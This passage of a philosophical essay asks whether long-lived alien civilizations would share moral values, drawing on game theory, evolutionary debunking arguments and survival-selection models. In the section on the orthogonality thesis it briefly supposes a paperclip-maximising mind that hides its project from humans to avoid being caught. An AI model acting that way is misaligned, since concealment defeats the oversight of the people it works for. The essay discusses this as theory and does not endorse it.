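In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston suggests that asking aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises or be just might reveal more than asking them the value of pi. He thinks the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

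A thought experiment by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt shows why Rolston could be right, but also how societies could share some rules and still differ in what they value most. One society values paperclips above everything, and another values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing and try to put resources where they do the most good, because this would help each society make more of what it values.

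Game theory explains why. Suppose that two members of the paperclip society trade repeatedly, and each cares about the size of its own pile. If both are honest, each gains 3 boxes of clips per trade. If both cheat, each gains 1. A cheat who meets an honest partner gains 5, and the partner gets nothing. After each trade there is a probability $w$ that the two will meet again, and a trader who has been cheated cheats from then on. Staying honest with an honest partner is worth

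$$3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-w}$$

boxes on average, while cheating from the start is worth

$$5 + \frac{w}{1-w}$$

Honesty does at least as well whenever $w$ is one half or more. The calculation is the same if the boxes hold staples, so the two societies could reach the same rule about honesty even if they share no final values (things they want for their own sake).

Rolston's examples are nearly all rules of this kind. They also give premise 3 some support, since a species whose members cannot keep promises will struggle to control its weapons by treaty. But knowing that honesty benefits regular trading partners is closer to practical knowledge than to moral truth. It also doesn't protect the weak. David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but that justice would not apply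 to them. The members of the paperclip society could be honest with each other and still kill such creatures for the iron in their bodies.

The historian of science Robert Richards makes a much stronger claim in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*. He holds that moral judgements are objective and universally binding, and that we cannot coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from ours. He holds this even though he accepts that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Charles Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

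Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human, but he did not expect every such conscience to approve of the same acts. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

One could defend Richards by saying, reasonably in the case of the bees, that they and we follow the same principle of doing what our community needs, in different circumstances. But each hive would be serving its own community, and two civilizations could likewise hold word for word the same principle and go to war over it. Immanuel Kant told a joke about this sort of harmony, in which King Francis I says he wants just what his brother Charles wants, namely Milan.

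Richards could also say that a code with nothing in common with ours would not count as a morality. That may be right about what the word "morality" means, but it would not stop a species from living by such a code for ten million years.

### Agreement without moral facts

Cotton-Barratt thinks convergence is likely whether or not there are moral facts. His "convergent morality thesis" of 2024 holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including humans, would end up wanting approximately the same things if they reflected for long enough. He gives this a probability of around 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, and says the figure does not feel robust.

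The thesis is a prediction about where minds end up, so it does not require moral realism. We could call whatever they converge on "good" without claiming that it was good before anyone wanted it. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the question of whether values converge from the question of whether realism is true. A realist and a Kantian anti-realist could agree that all humans would reach the same ideals through reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are true. Another realist could agree with a Humean anti-realist that human values will never converge, yet insist that one set of values is correct. Neither agreement nor disagreement among survivors would therefore settle whether premise 1 is true of morality.

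Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from humans. People can reach moral conclusions that would have persuaded their former selves, and he is more inclined to adopt others' views when they have thought long and hard about a question. If he were giving someone control of the universe, he would care more about whether they would seriously try to work out the right thing to do than about their current opinions. He holds these intuitions more strongly about ethics than about aesthetics, but less securely than about mathematics.

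People may agree about values simply because they belong to the same species and have often read the same books. One reader suggested that conformism could explain the agreement, in which case it would not extend to societies that had never been in contact. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his intuitions are weaker for people from distant cultures.

He also considers how human morality may have outgrown its origins. Much of it, he thinks, developed because it helped to produce more humans, but people who reflect on it now care about other things. If so, he sees three possible outcomes:

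- Each human would eventually want something significantly different (40 per cent).
- Many humans would agree, but because of quirks of our species, so we could not expect aliens to join them (15 per cent).
- Human morality would approach something more universal, which at least some aliens would reach too (45 per cent).

He gives the human-only outcome the lowest probability because it is the most complicated, requiring reflection to make humans agree with one another but not with other species. This seems too quick, because humans share a body plan, a long childhood and most of their evolutionary history, so they could plausibly agree only with one another. In a follow-up essay, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he himself mentions the risk that social aliens shaped by evolution would not converge on our morality.

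The 45 per cent for direct convergence is also well below his 75 per cent for the thesis as a whole. Part of the difference may arise because he also counts an indirect route, in which distant minds who cannot communicate reason about what the others would do and arrive at a common bargain. Critics replied that people who strike a bargain have not converged. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price, for example, still want different prices. Dai leaves such bargains out of his first possibility for the same reason, while Cotton-Barratt is not sure that the line between bargaining and convergence is clear.

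Even if the thesis is true, agreement among a non-tiny fraction of possible minds may not be enough for the convergence argument. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible minds would end up agreeing with us and the other 95 per cent would divide into a dozen camps, each satisfied with its own conclusions. The thesis would hold, but old civilizations would still disagree about what matters.

Values could also diverge over time, because an old civilization will probably have replaced its basic concepts more than once. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens to values when someone restates them in new concepts. Very similar values might end up far apart if small details of the restatement matter a great deal. It is also possible that very different values would converge, because they turn out to concern the same underlying thing. Suppose that two species both value personal survival,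 and then both learn to copy minds. One decides that a person survives in a copy, and the other decides that the person has died. They may then disagree about whether traveling by copying kills the traveler, though both still value survival.

### Ruse's useful illusion

In 1985 the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse published the essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" A year later, Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species. They could easily imagine intelligent aliens who thought cannibalism highly moral.

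Ruse (2009) argues more fully in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* that morality is an adaptation, like hands and teeth. Our ancestors did better when they cooperated, and they cooperated more reliably because they felt obliged to. This feeling works only if the obligation seems objective. People who believed that theft was merely something they disliked would have no authority to criticise a thief, and Ruse thinks morality would soon collapse. So natural selection left us with the illusion that right and wrong exist independently of us. An alien species could have the same conviction about a quite different code, so an old civilization's confidence in its morality would not be evidence that the morality was true.

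A realist can reply that evolution also lets us see an oncoming train, and the train is real. Ruse instead compares moral feelings to spiritualism. During the First World War, bereaved parents went to mediums and believed they heard from their dead sons. Grief and imagination explain what they heard, so we don't need to suppose that the dead spoke. Ruse argues that the benefits of cooperation similarly explain moral feelings without any moral facts.

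Any explanation of why people see trains has to mention trains, since jumping off the track helps only if a train is coming. But feeding a child helps the parent's genes whether or not the parent has a duty to do it. However, we also have independent evidence against the mediums, and none like it against morality. Ruse notes that some of the sons who had supposedly reported being happy in the afterlife were lying wounded in field hospitals.

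Ruse's example of another morality that could have evolved takes its name from John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. Dulles hated the Russians, felt morally obliged to, and knew they hated him. Each side expected the other to strike back, so a kind of cooperation followed. Ruse thinks humans could have evolved with hatred of their neighbours as their highest duty and still have lived together in reasonable order. The trading example allows for this, since the traders stay honest because they expect retaliation, whether or not they like each other.

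Some species of this kind might not survive. The Cold War nearly became a nuclear war more than once, and von Hoerner's reasoning about repeated risks applies to any peace that rests on threats. A species that kept the peace through affection might last longer. But a species whose members hate each other could also survive by building better safeguards, such as reliable early warning, without giving up its hatred.

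Ruse's final step is harder to accept. He says most people use "objective morality" to mean something that any decent person would discover if they worked hard enough at it. He concludes that no such morality exists, because evolution might have given all of us false moral beliefs. A realist can avoid this conclusion by accepting that moral truth may be hidden, but this does little to help the convergence argument, because civilizations would have no way of finding it.

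### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the most influential argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It is a debunking argument: it aims to show that the causes of our moral beliefs would have produced them whether or not they were true. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Most people think that they have reason to stay alive and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants.
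2. According to the realist, some things are valuable independently of what anyone values.
3. Either the influence of natural selection has some relation to these independent truths, or it has none.
4. If it has none, our values are probably far from the truth. Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection is not much help, because we can only test some of our values against others, and the same forces shaped those too.
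5. If there is a relation, the realist has to say what it is. The natural suggestion is that ancestors who perceived moral truths had more descendants because they perceived them. But a simpler explanation is that valuing your children makes you look after them, whether or not they have any independent value.
6. So the realist must accept either that we know almost nothing about value or that a poor scientific explanation is correct.

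Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, two species that began with different attitudes could both reflect perfectly and never agree about what is valuable.

The dilemma also arises for whole civilizations. Suppose astronomers contacted a hundred old civilizations and found that all condemned cruelty. A supporter of the convergence argument would say that they survived because they had recognised a moral truth. A simpler explanation is that cruel civilizations tend to use their weapons on themselves, and this works equally well whether or not cruelty is objectively wrong. So even if Premise 3 is correct about which species die, we would learn from the survivors' agreement only which values a civilization can hold without destroying itself.

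To support her case, Street suggests that we would have different basic values if we had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg doubts that such species could moralise at all, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* Human children take so long to grow up that their parents need to stay together and get help from others, and Wielenberg thinks this arrangement shaped our moral sense. If every moral species needs a long childhood, alien moralities might resemble ours more than Street's examples suggest, but Wielenberg has only one moral species to generalise from. He says only that social insects are too different from us for anyone to judge whether the laws of nature would allow them a morality.

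### Replies to the dilemma

David Enoch accepts that natural selection did not track moral truth but denies that it would be a coincidence if our values were roughly right. Two clocks can agree without either controlling the other if someone set both. Enoch argues that survival similarly connects our values to moral truth. Natural selection gave us attitudes that promote survival, and he takes survival to be at least somewhat good, so these attitudes are roughly right.

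This shows that step 4 is unjustified as it stands, because our values can be related to the truth without anyone perceiving it. Street objects that Enoch has assumed a moral claim, that survival is good, when she was questioning our ability to recognise true moral claims. Enoch can answer that we also have to rely on our senses to check whether they are reliable. That seems a fair defence for someone who is already a realist, though it would not persuade anyone else.

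Enoch's reply is less useful when applied to aliens. It suggests that any evolved species would be right to put some value on survival, but it does not specify whose survival matters, or how much survival matters compared with honesty or pleasure. Darwin's bees and their human critics both put some value on survival, despite their moral disagreement.

In a 2012 article, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines some moral beliefs but not others. Natural selection easily explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, so we have reason to distrust those attitudes. It does not easily explain the principle, which they take from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. A creature that acted on this principle would give resources to strangers and leave fewer descendants.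 They think we grasp this principle by reason. We evolved the ability to reason because it was useful for other things, but it also lets us do advanced physics and mathematics, which did not help our ancestors survive or reproduce.

This reply helps the convergence argument more than the others do. A species that can build nuclear weapons can do physics. If the same ability also lets a species see that everyone's good counts equally, technological species everywhere could discover it, whether they descended from apes or from something like bees.

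However, the principle leaves open what anyone's good consists of, a problem the philosopher Guy Kahane raised in 2014. The belief that pain is bad looks like a product of natural selection, since animals that did not mind being burned would have been less likely to survive. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer distrust every belief that evolution explains, they have to distrust this one too, and they can no longer say what we should promote when we promote everyone's good equally. They can reply that we know pain is bad directly, from what it feels like, but a defender of family loyalty may claim to know the value of loving a child in the same way. Two alien species might well agree that everyone counts equally while one maximised pleasure and the other maximised obedience.

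Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that people have some ability to see moral truths, and that those who see them a little sooner gradually persuade the rest. He used this to explain why, over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and judicial torture, given women the vote and come to disapprove of wars of conquest. Genes change too slowly to explain these reforms, and Huemer thinks they are too similar in direction to be random cultural drift.

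Huemer is right that genetic evolution cannot fully explain what people value. But *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* points out that a trend towards agreement does not support realism unless people converged for the right reasons. Societies might have given up slavery because they recognised that it was wrong, because industry made it less profitable, or because a powerful navy stopped their ships. These societies also influenced one another, which isolated planets could not do.

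### Knowing the truth and acting on it

Even if every old civilization discovered the same moral truths, they might not care about them. The essayist Brian Tomasik wrote that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but would not feel obliged to obey it, and would go on doing whatever moved him most.

Internalists about moral motivation think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it, while externalists think a person can make that judgement without being motivated at all. Respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey split almost evenly between the two views. Dai's first possibility requires more than ordinary internalism, because the facts have to motivate almost every sophisticated mind strongly enough to shape its other preferences. A commenter on his post called the idea of a fact that would motivate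 every possible mind a kind of projection, in which we mistake a fact's effect on us for a property of the fact.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about Street's imaginary communities. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had argued that two communities with different values might both be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, and that one community's moral terms might pick out a more natural property than the other's. The paper accepts this but argues that the real difficulty is deciding how to act. If an act is good in the human sense and bad in the bees' sense, the two species can agree on both statements and still have to decide whether to do it.

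The orthogonality thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A mind that wanted only paperclips could use physics, economics and even human psychology to make them. It could learn that humans consider its project monstrous and use that knowledge to avoid being caught. There are exceptions. For example, a very intelligent mind would not stay that way for long if its main goal was to be stupid.

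The thesis is about which minds could exist, while the convergence argument is about which minds are common among survivors. Both could be true if minds with bizarre goals were possible but evolution and history hardly ever produced them. A participant in an online discussion between Dai and Jim Buhler, a researcher on the values of future civilizations, took a similar view, that the thesis is almost certainly false of minds produced by natural selection but true of those produced by Q-learning, a method of training software by reward. Natural selection surely restricts goals, since no species evolves to want only paperclips, but it still allows goals as different as those of wolves and sheep.

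### Buhler's seven conditions

Buhler argued in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023) that few civilizations would ever act on a moral truth. For a civilization to do so, he says, all of the following must hold:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
3. The civilization finds something it recognises as a moral truth.
4. It accepts what it has found unconditionally, even if it is highly counterintuitive.
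5. What it has found really is the moral truth.
6. It succeeds in acting accordingly.
7. It does so forever, without its values drifting.

Buhler gives no probabilities. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance that all seven hold would be $0.8^7$, or about 21 per cent. But this figure may be a poor guide to how much civilizations would agree, because two of the conditions, that a moral truth exists and that it can be found, presumably hold for every civilization or for none. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that both hold, and that each civilization then has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the other five. There is then a 50 per cent chance that $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent, of civilizations act on the moral truth, and a 50 per cent chance that none do.

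A long list of conditions can also make a task look harder than it is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because people deliberately design for it. Perhaps civilizations could aim at moral truth in the same way. But aircraft designers learn of their mistakes from crashes, while a civilization with false values gets no such evidence unless those values happen to be dangerous.

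The last condition is very demanding for an old civilization. If its values had a 1 per cent chance of drifting away from the truth in each thousand years, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of keeping them for a million years. It might return to them later, particularly if whatever first led it to the truth was still at work. Another commenter objected that the list as a whole is too strict, because humans fail most of the conditions and moral facts still occasionally influence what they do. Occasional influence might be enough for the weak conclusion that survivors share some values.

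Buhler's other reason for doubt is that competition favours values suited to survival and expansion, and he sees no reason to think that the moral truth is among them. (The models of rivalry between civilizations address how strong that competition would be.) A reader suggested an opposite selection effect, in which civilizations that want to find the moral truth have a reason to avoid extinction so that they can keep looking. But this reason isn't specific to seeking moral truth, since a civilization that wants to make paperclips also has to survive to do so.

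Dai replied that Buhler had overlooked philosophy. He suggested that there may be a general skill of "doing philosophy" that can uncover all kinds of philosophical truth, and that perhaps no civilization can become truly powerful unless it has this skill and its members generally act on the results. As evidence, he said that philosophy seems to have helped the West dominate the Earth, for example through the invention of logic and science. He added that he was very uncertain and had little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

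Buhler had not seriously considered that the most powerful civilizations might be the ones that had learned to meet conditions 3 to 7, with the others left behind, and he said the suggestion had changed his view somewhat. But he pointed out that power doesn't affect whether there is a moral truth or whether it can be found. He also thought Dai's argument would work only if the orthogonality thesis were almost completely false. This overstates what Dai needs, since Dai can allow that powerful minds with false values are possible as long as they are rare. But Buhler's objection does identify the argument's weak point, the assumption that the skill needed for power also produces good values.

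Dai's example of the West counts against that assumption. Another participant in the discussion replied that Western domination involved genocides, colonization and two world wars, and that farmed animals have fared worse since factory farming began. Logic and science helped the West dominate because they led to firearms and better ships. The West also had moral philosophy but was slow to act on it. Francis Hutcheson, the professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, argued against slavery, but Britain did not abolish its slave trade until 1807, 61 years after his death. This delay suggests that good arguments do not move a powerful society very much, although a civilization with a million years ahead of it could take even longer and still act on them.

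## Mathematical models of selection by survival

Good arguments may change a society only slowly, but the convergence argument doesn't depend on persuasion if civilizations with false beliefs die out. Mathematical models can show how deadly crises would have to be for this selection to work, and which kinds of civilization would survive. Scientists built most of these models to study other questions, such as the Fermi paradox and the habitability of planets.

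### Survivors without offspring

Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduced selection by survival to a game. They wanted to know why planets that have had life for a very long time seem so well suited to keeping it. Each die in the game stands for an inhabited planet, though it could equally stand for a civilization. Someone rolls a very large number of dice with $M$ sides, once each, and the number a die shows is the number of rounds it lasts. All the 1s leave the table after the first round, all the 2s after the second, and so on. In round $t$ the remaining dice show every number from $t$ to $M$ in equal proportions, so their average is

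$$\frac{M+t}{2}$$

With ten-sided dice, the average in the first round is 5.5. By the ninth round only the 9s and 10s remain, and the average has risen to 9.5.

The rise happened without any die changing its number. Arthur and Nicholson call it a "sampling artefact" and acknowledge that life on a planet may have survived because of some useful feature or by luck.

The game differs from Darwinian selection in that the 10s have no offspring. If they did, their descendants could replace the lost dice, and a few might be 11s. Instead, the number of dice only falls, and no 11 can ever appear. A useful mutation that begins in one animal can spread to a million descendants. Without reproduction, if only one civilization in a million has found a safe way to live, that way of life can become universal only if the other 999,999 die.

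A die's number is its lifetime, so the game tells us nothing yet about beliefs. We can add them by painting a tenth of the dice red. If the paint has nothing to do with the numbers, about a tenth of the survivors will be red in every round. The proportion rises only if red dice tend to have higher numbers. (When very few dice remain, they might all be red by chance, and two or three old civilizations might likewise agree by accident.)

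Since collapse need not be final, another of Arthur and Nicholson's games is also relevant. A single die starts with one side, and the player rolls it again whenever its time runs out. Each time it lands on its highest number, it gains a side. After $t$ steps the number showing is, on average, about

$$\frac{2\sqrt[3]{6t}+1}{3}$$

That is about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 25 after 8,000. Unlike the dice in the first game, this one actually improves, because it keeps something from each success. On a planet, the memory might be species that survive a mass extinction in a refuge. For a civilization, it might be a library. If civilizations usually recover from their collapses with their libraries intact, old ones could well know more than young ones, but they would have gained that knowledge by learning, not by selection. Each would also build on its own records, which could preserve its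 particular errors along with its discoveries.

### How strong the filter must be

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one species in ten is aligned with reality, judged by beliefs that someone has named in advance. In each crisis an aligned species has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and any other species has a 5 per cent chance. By Bayes' theorem, the proportion of survivors that are aligned after one crisis is

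$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

or 53 per cent. After three such crises it is 99 per cent.

This is what the convergence argument needs, but only 1.3 per cent of all species remain after three crises. Whether that is enough depends on how many there were at the start. The astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan calculated that even if the odds against a high-technology species were a thousand trillion to one, about a thousand would still have arisen in our region of the cosmos, according to the University of Rochester. If 1.3 per cent of those survived, about 13 would remain.

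The outcome depends on the ratio between the two survival rates. Each crisis multiplies the odds that a survivor is aligned by this ratio, which is 10 in the example. If survival is mostly luck, so that the non-aligned have a 40 per cent chance of surviving each crisis instead of 5, the ratio falls to 1.25 and only 18 per cent of the survivors are aligned after three crises. It would take 31 crises to raise that figure to 99 per cent, and by then only about one species in 21 billion would be left. Even if every one of von Hoerner's 2 billion habitable planets had produced a technological species, the Galaxy would probably contain no survivors.

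The calculation also assumes that the crises are independent. If whatever gets a species through a nuclear crisis also gets it through engineered disease and the ruin of its environment, the later crises eliminate no more species, and the proportion of aligned survivors stays at 53 per cent however many crises follow.

An advantage unrelated to belief weakens convergence even more. Suppose that 5 per cent of species, aligned or not, live somewhere so safe that they survive every crisis, and that the rest face the original odds of surviving each one, 50 per cent if aligned and 5 per cent if not. After two crises, 38 per cent of survivors are aligned. This falls to 27 per cent after three and is back to the initial 10 per cent after ten. The early crises remove most of the non-aligned species on ordinary worlds, and the later ones remove the aligned species there too. Almost all the remaining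 survivors are then from safe worlds, where species are no more likely to be aligned than in the original population. So a longer series of crises does not always make the survivors more alike in their beliefs.

### Forgiving planets

Some planets may really be safer than others in this way. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, modelled civilizations that get their energy by burning fuel. In their model, burning has two effects on a population of $N$ people. It raises the growth rate from its starting value $R_0$ to

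$$R_0\left(1 + \frac{P - P_0}{\Delta P}\right)$$

where $P$ is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, $P_0$ is the amount before industry began, and $\Delta P$ is the increase that doubles the growth rate. Here carbon dioxide is a stand-in for technology. But it also warms the planet from $T_0$ to $T$, and this subtracts

$$R_0\left(\frac{T - T_0}{\Delta T}\right)^2$$

from the growth rate, where $\Delta T$ is the warming that the civilization can tolerate. Everyone emits the same amount each year, and a ceiling of 20 billion people stands for what the planet can support.

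Savitch and colleagues fitted the model to Earth from 1820 onward, with a tolerance of 5 degrees, and it closely followed the rise in population and temperature. They then ran it with the planet in different orbits. Slightly nearer the sun, the planet needs only about 9 parts per million of carbon dioxide to be as warm as Earth was before industry, while slightly farther out it needs about 5,500. Warming depends roughly on how many times the carbon dioxide doubles, so adding a small amount warms the closer planet a lot and the farther one hardly at all. The population peaks at about a thousandth of what the planet could support in the closer orbit and at 89 per cent in the farther one.

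The two populations burn fuel in the same way and tolerate the same amount of warming, so the difference comes entirely from the air they started with, not from their beliefs. The second planet is an extreme case, since its carbon dioxide is slightly above the level that Savitch and colleagues treat as the limit for animal life. They found that climate change would cut short the growth of most civilizations on planets within that limit.

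Savitch and colleagues did not let the inhabitants respond, and nothing in their model removes carbon dioxide from the air. So the model shows which civilizations run into a climate crisis, and how soon, but not which ones get out of it. Beliefs could still affect whether a civilization gets out, and they might also matter through the tolerance $\Delta T$, which covers its social organisation as well as its members' biology. When the researchers set $\Delta T$ below 5 degrees, populations shrank substantially within about a century, or roughly four generations in the model.

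An earlier model by Frank and other colleagues does let a population respond to the environmental damage it causes. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes. The population may overshoot and die back to a fraction of its peak, which Frank illustrates by asking us to imagine losing seven out of every ten people we know. It may collapse completely. It may notice the damage, switch from a resource like oil to one like sunlight, and settle at a steady level. Or it may make the same switch, appear stable for a while, and collapse anyway because the planet was already changing.

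The last outcome is a problem for premise 3, that survival depends on being aligned with reality. The population understood its problem and acted on it, but too late. Another population might have made the same switch a century earlier because it had run out of oil, and survived without understanding anything about its climate. Frank told Scientific American that he and his colleagues did not mean that any particular history was bound to happen on a particular planet. The model can therefore show that a well-informed civilization might die this way, but not how often. It also draws partly on the history of Easter Island, which is disputed.

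Frank has asked whether surviving such a crisis is like threading a needle or crossing a wide valley, a question that Centauri Dreams' *Drake Equation* (2015) discusses. Either answer is a problem for the convergence argument. If survival is easy, most civilizations survive whatever they believe, so survival does little to select among beliefs. If survival is hard, the selection is severe, but a civilization may survive because conditions on its planet were favorable.

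In *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017), Frank, Alberti and Kleidon argue that all worlds with long-lived, energy-intensive civilizations must have some thermodynamic properties in common. This predicted convergence has a firmer basis than most claims about shared beliefs, because the laws of thermodynamics hold on every planet. But two worlds could handle energy in much the same way even if their inhabitants had very different beliefs.

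### Restraint

If fast growth destroys civilizations, the survivors should be the ones that grow slowly. Haqq-Misra and Baum used this idea in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) to explain why we see no aliens. They were answering Michael Hart, who reasoned that explorers spreading from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years, so if such explorers had ever existed, they would be here.

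Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that Hart's conclusion assumes very fast growth, which human populations have often failed to sustain. Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so consumption cannot grow exponentially forever. If aliens face similar limits, fast-growing civilizations either slow down or collapse. The absence of visitors would then show only that no fast-growing civilization has lasted. Slow-growing civilizations could be common, and so could the remnants of collapsed ones.

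Haqq-Misra and Baum make this argument without equations or probabilities, and they concede that it isn't logically conclusive, because nobody can prove that we haven't observed a fast-growing civilization. Their survivors also include two kinds of civilization. Some grew fast, ran into trouble and changed. Others always grew slowly, and they cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as a human example. The first kind may have learned something from a crisis that the second kind may never have faced.

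Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give knowledge a larger role. Their argument begins with cities. When a city doubles in population, its wages, patents and crimes more than double, because each person has more contacts. They tend to grow in proportion to $N^\beta$, with $\beta$ around 1.2, so a doubling of the population multiplies them by about 2.3. If the resources for growth follow the same rule, the population obeys an equation of the form

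$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^\beta - bN$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and the second term is the cost of keeping people alive. With $\beta$ above 1, a large enough population becomes infinite in a finite time. (Von Hoerner's formula for the human population is the case where $\beta$ is 2 and $b$ is zero.)

No real population becomes infinite, so the city either collapses or makes an innovation big enough to change the constants and start the clock again. But each new cycle begins with more people, and the time before the next crisis is roughly proportional to

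$$\frac{1}{N^{\beta-1}}$$

Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet whose inhabitants all communicate electronically would behave like one enormous city. It would need innovations at shorter and shorter intervals, until a war, disaster or wave of misinformation delayed one for too long and the civilization collapsed. They call this asymptotic burnout.

The urgency of the danger depends on $\beta$ and on how much the population grows in each cycle. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the population has to grow 32-fold before the interval halves. Wong and Bartlett say that as long as $\beta$ is below 2, the intervals add up to an infinite time, so a civilization that never missed an innovation could last forever. That is true if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle doubles the population instead, and $\beta$ is still 1.2, every interval is about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and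 all of them together last less than eight times as long as the first. If the first cycle took 1,000 years, the civilization would last under 8,000 years, even if it made every innovation on time.

A civilization can avoid burnout through what Wong and Bartlett call homeostatic awakening, in which it sees where its growth is leading and gives priority to stability instead. It has to see this early enough to work out how to change course before burnout. They expect civilizations' lifetimes to fall into two groups, one very short and the other much longer. As small-scale precedents, they mention the ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling.

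Of these models, this one comes closest to premise 3, because its survivors survive by sharing a true belief about how civilizations grow. But Wong and Bartlett admit that a civilization might also stop growing by accident, for example because its members became absorbed in virtual worlds. They also discuss Bhutan, whose government aims to maximise happiness instead of economic output, largely because of its Buddhist ideals. They are unsure how much Bhutan proves, but it suggests that a society can come to favour restraint without studying the mathematics of growth.

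The model also depends on treating a planet as a city, an assumption that Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) doubt in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*. A pattern that holds at one level can disappear at another. Comparisons between countries once suggested a link between dietary fat and breast cancer, but studies of individuals did not bear it out. Scaling also differs among cities. In India the average exponent for crime is about 0.87, and with an exponent below 1, the population in the equation never becomes infinite. Jackson and Criado-Perez add that governments can learn from one another's disasters, as they did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. They claim only that continued growth has a non-negligible chance, which is enough to show that burnout and awakening are not the only possible outcomes.

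### Risks that change with age

If old civilizations die less often than young ones, they may have learned how to survive. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) offers a way to model how the death rate changes with age. Technosignatures are detectable traces of technology, and they can outlast their makers. The Voyager probes, for example, might still be drifting through space millions of years after we have gone. The paper's results therefore concern the lifetimes of traces, but the same mathematics can describe the lifetimes of civilizations.

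They use the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to predict when machines will fail. The chance of lasting at least $\tau$ years is

$$S(\tau) = e^{-(\tau/t_s)^k}$$

where $t_s$ sets the time scale and $k$ determines how the danger changes with age. If $k$ is greater than 1, the danger increases with age, as it does for people. If $k$ equals 1, it stays the same, and if $k$ is less than 1, it falls.

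The value of $k$ strongly affects how many civilizations survive to a great age. With a time scale of 10,000 years, 37 per cent reach that age whatever $k$ is. If the danger is constant ($k = 1$), the chance of lasting a million years is $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. If $k$ is 0.2, the chance is about 8 per cent.

Balbi and Ćirković combined all three patterns in a simulation where the danger rises for the first 1,000 years, stays constant until year 10,000 and then falls. Of 10 million simulated technosignatures, half lasted less than about 800 years, but more than 100,000 lasted over a million years. As in Sagan's estimate, a small minority that gets past the dangerous early period may be enough for premise 4.

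They chose these figures to illustrate a possibility, not to make a prediction. They suggest that the danger might fall because artificial life replaces biological life, or because a society becomes very stable. But the death rate can also fall without any civilization becoming safer. In the original illustration, with survival chances of 50 and 5 per cent, about 9.5 per cent of all species survive the first crisis. Of those that reach the second crisis, 29 per cent survive it, and of those that reach the third, 46 per cent do. The survival rate rises because the more fragile species die out, while each species faces the same odds at every crisis. An observer could mistake this for species learning from experience. So even if astronomers discovered that old civilizations rarely die, they would not know whether those civilizations had grown wiser, had been robust from the start or just lived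 on safe planets.

### The most dangerous few

All these models treat a civilization as a unit with one set of habits. The physician John Sotos's model, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, divides it into $E$ separate actors, each of which could destroy it. An actor may be a person, a group or a state. Each has the same probability $P$ of causing the destruction in a given year, whether from hatred, madness or a simple mistake. They act independently, and the first one to do it ends the civilization. The chance of surviving $y$ years is then

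$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

and the median lifetime is about $0.7/(EP)$ years.

Sotos counts only about two such actors on Earth today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median lifetime to be at least 1,000 years, each must have at most about a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending civilization. He fears that biotechnology will greatly increase the number of actors, because an engineered germ can spread by itself. Between 2008 and 2015, over 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques, and nearly 180,000 of them published at least five.

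If a million people could release such a germ, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing it, the median lifetime of a civilization would be about 700 years. After 56,000 years, one civilization in $10^{24}$ would be left, and $10^{24}$ is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. Sotos suggests that this could be the Great Filter.

In reality some people are far more dangerous than others. If each actor has a different probability, the median becomes about

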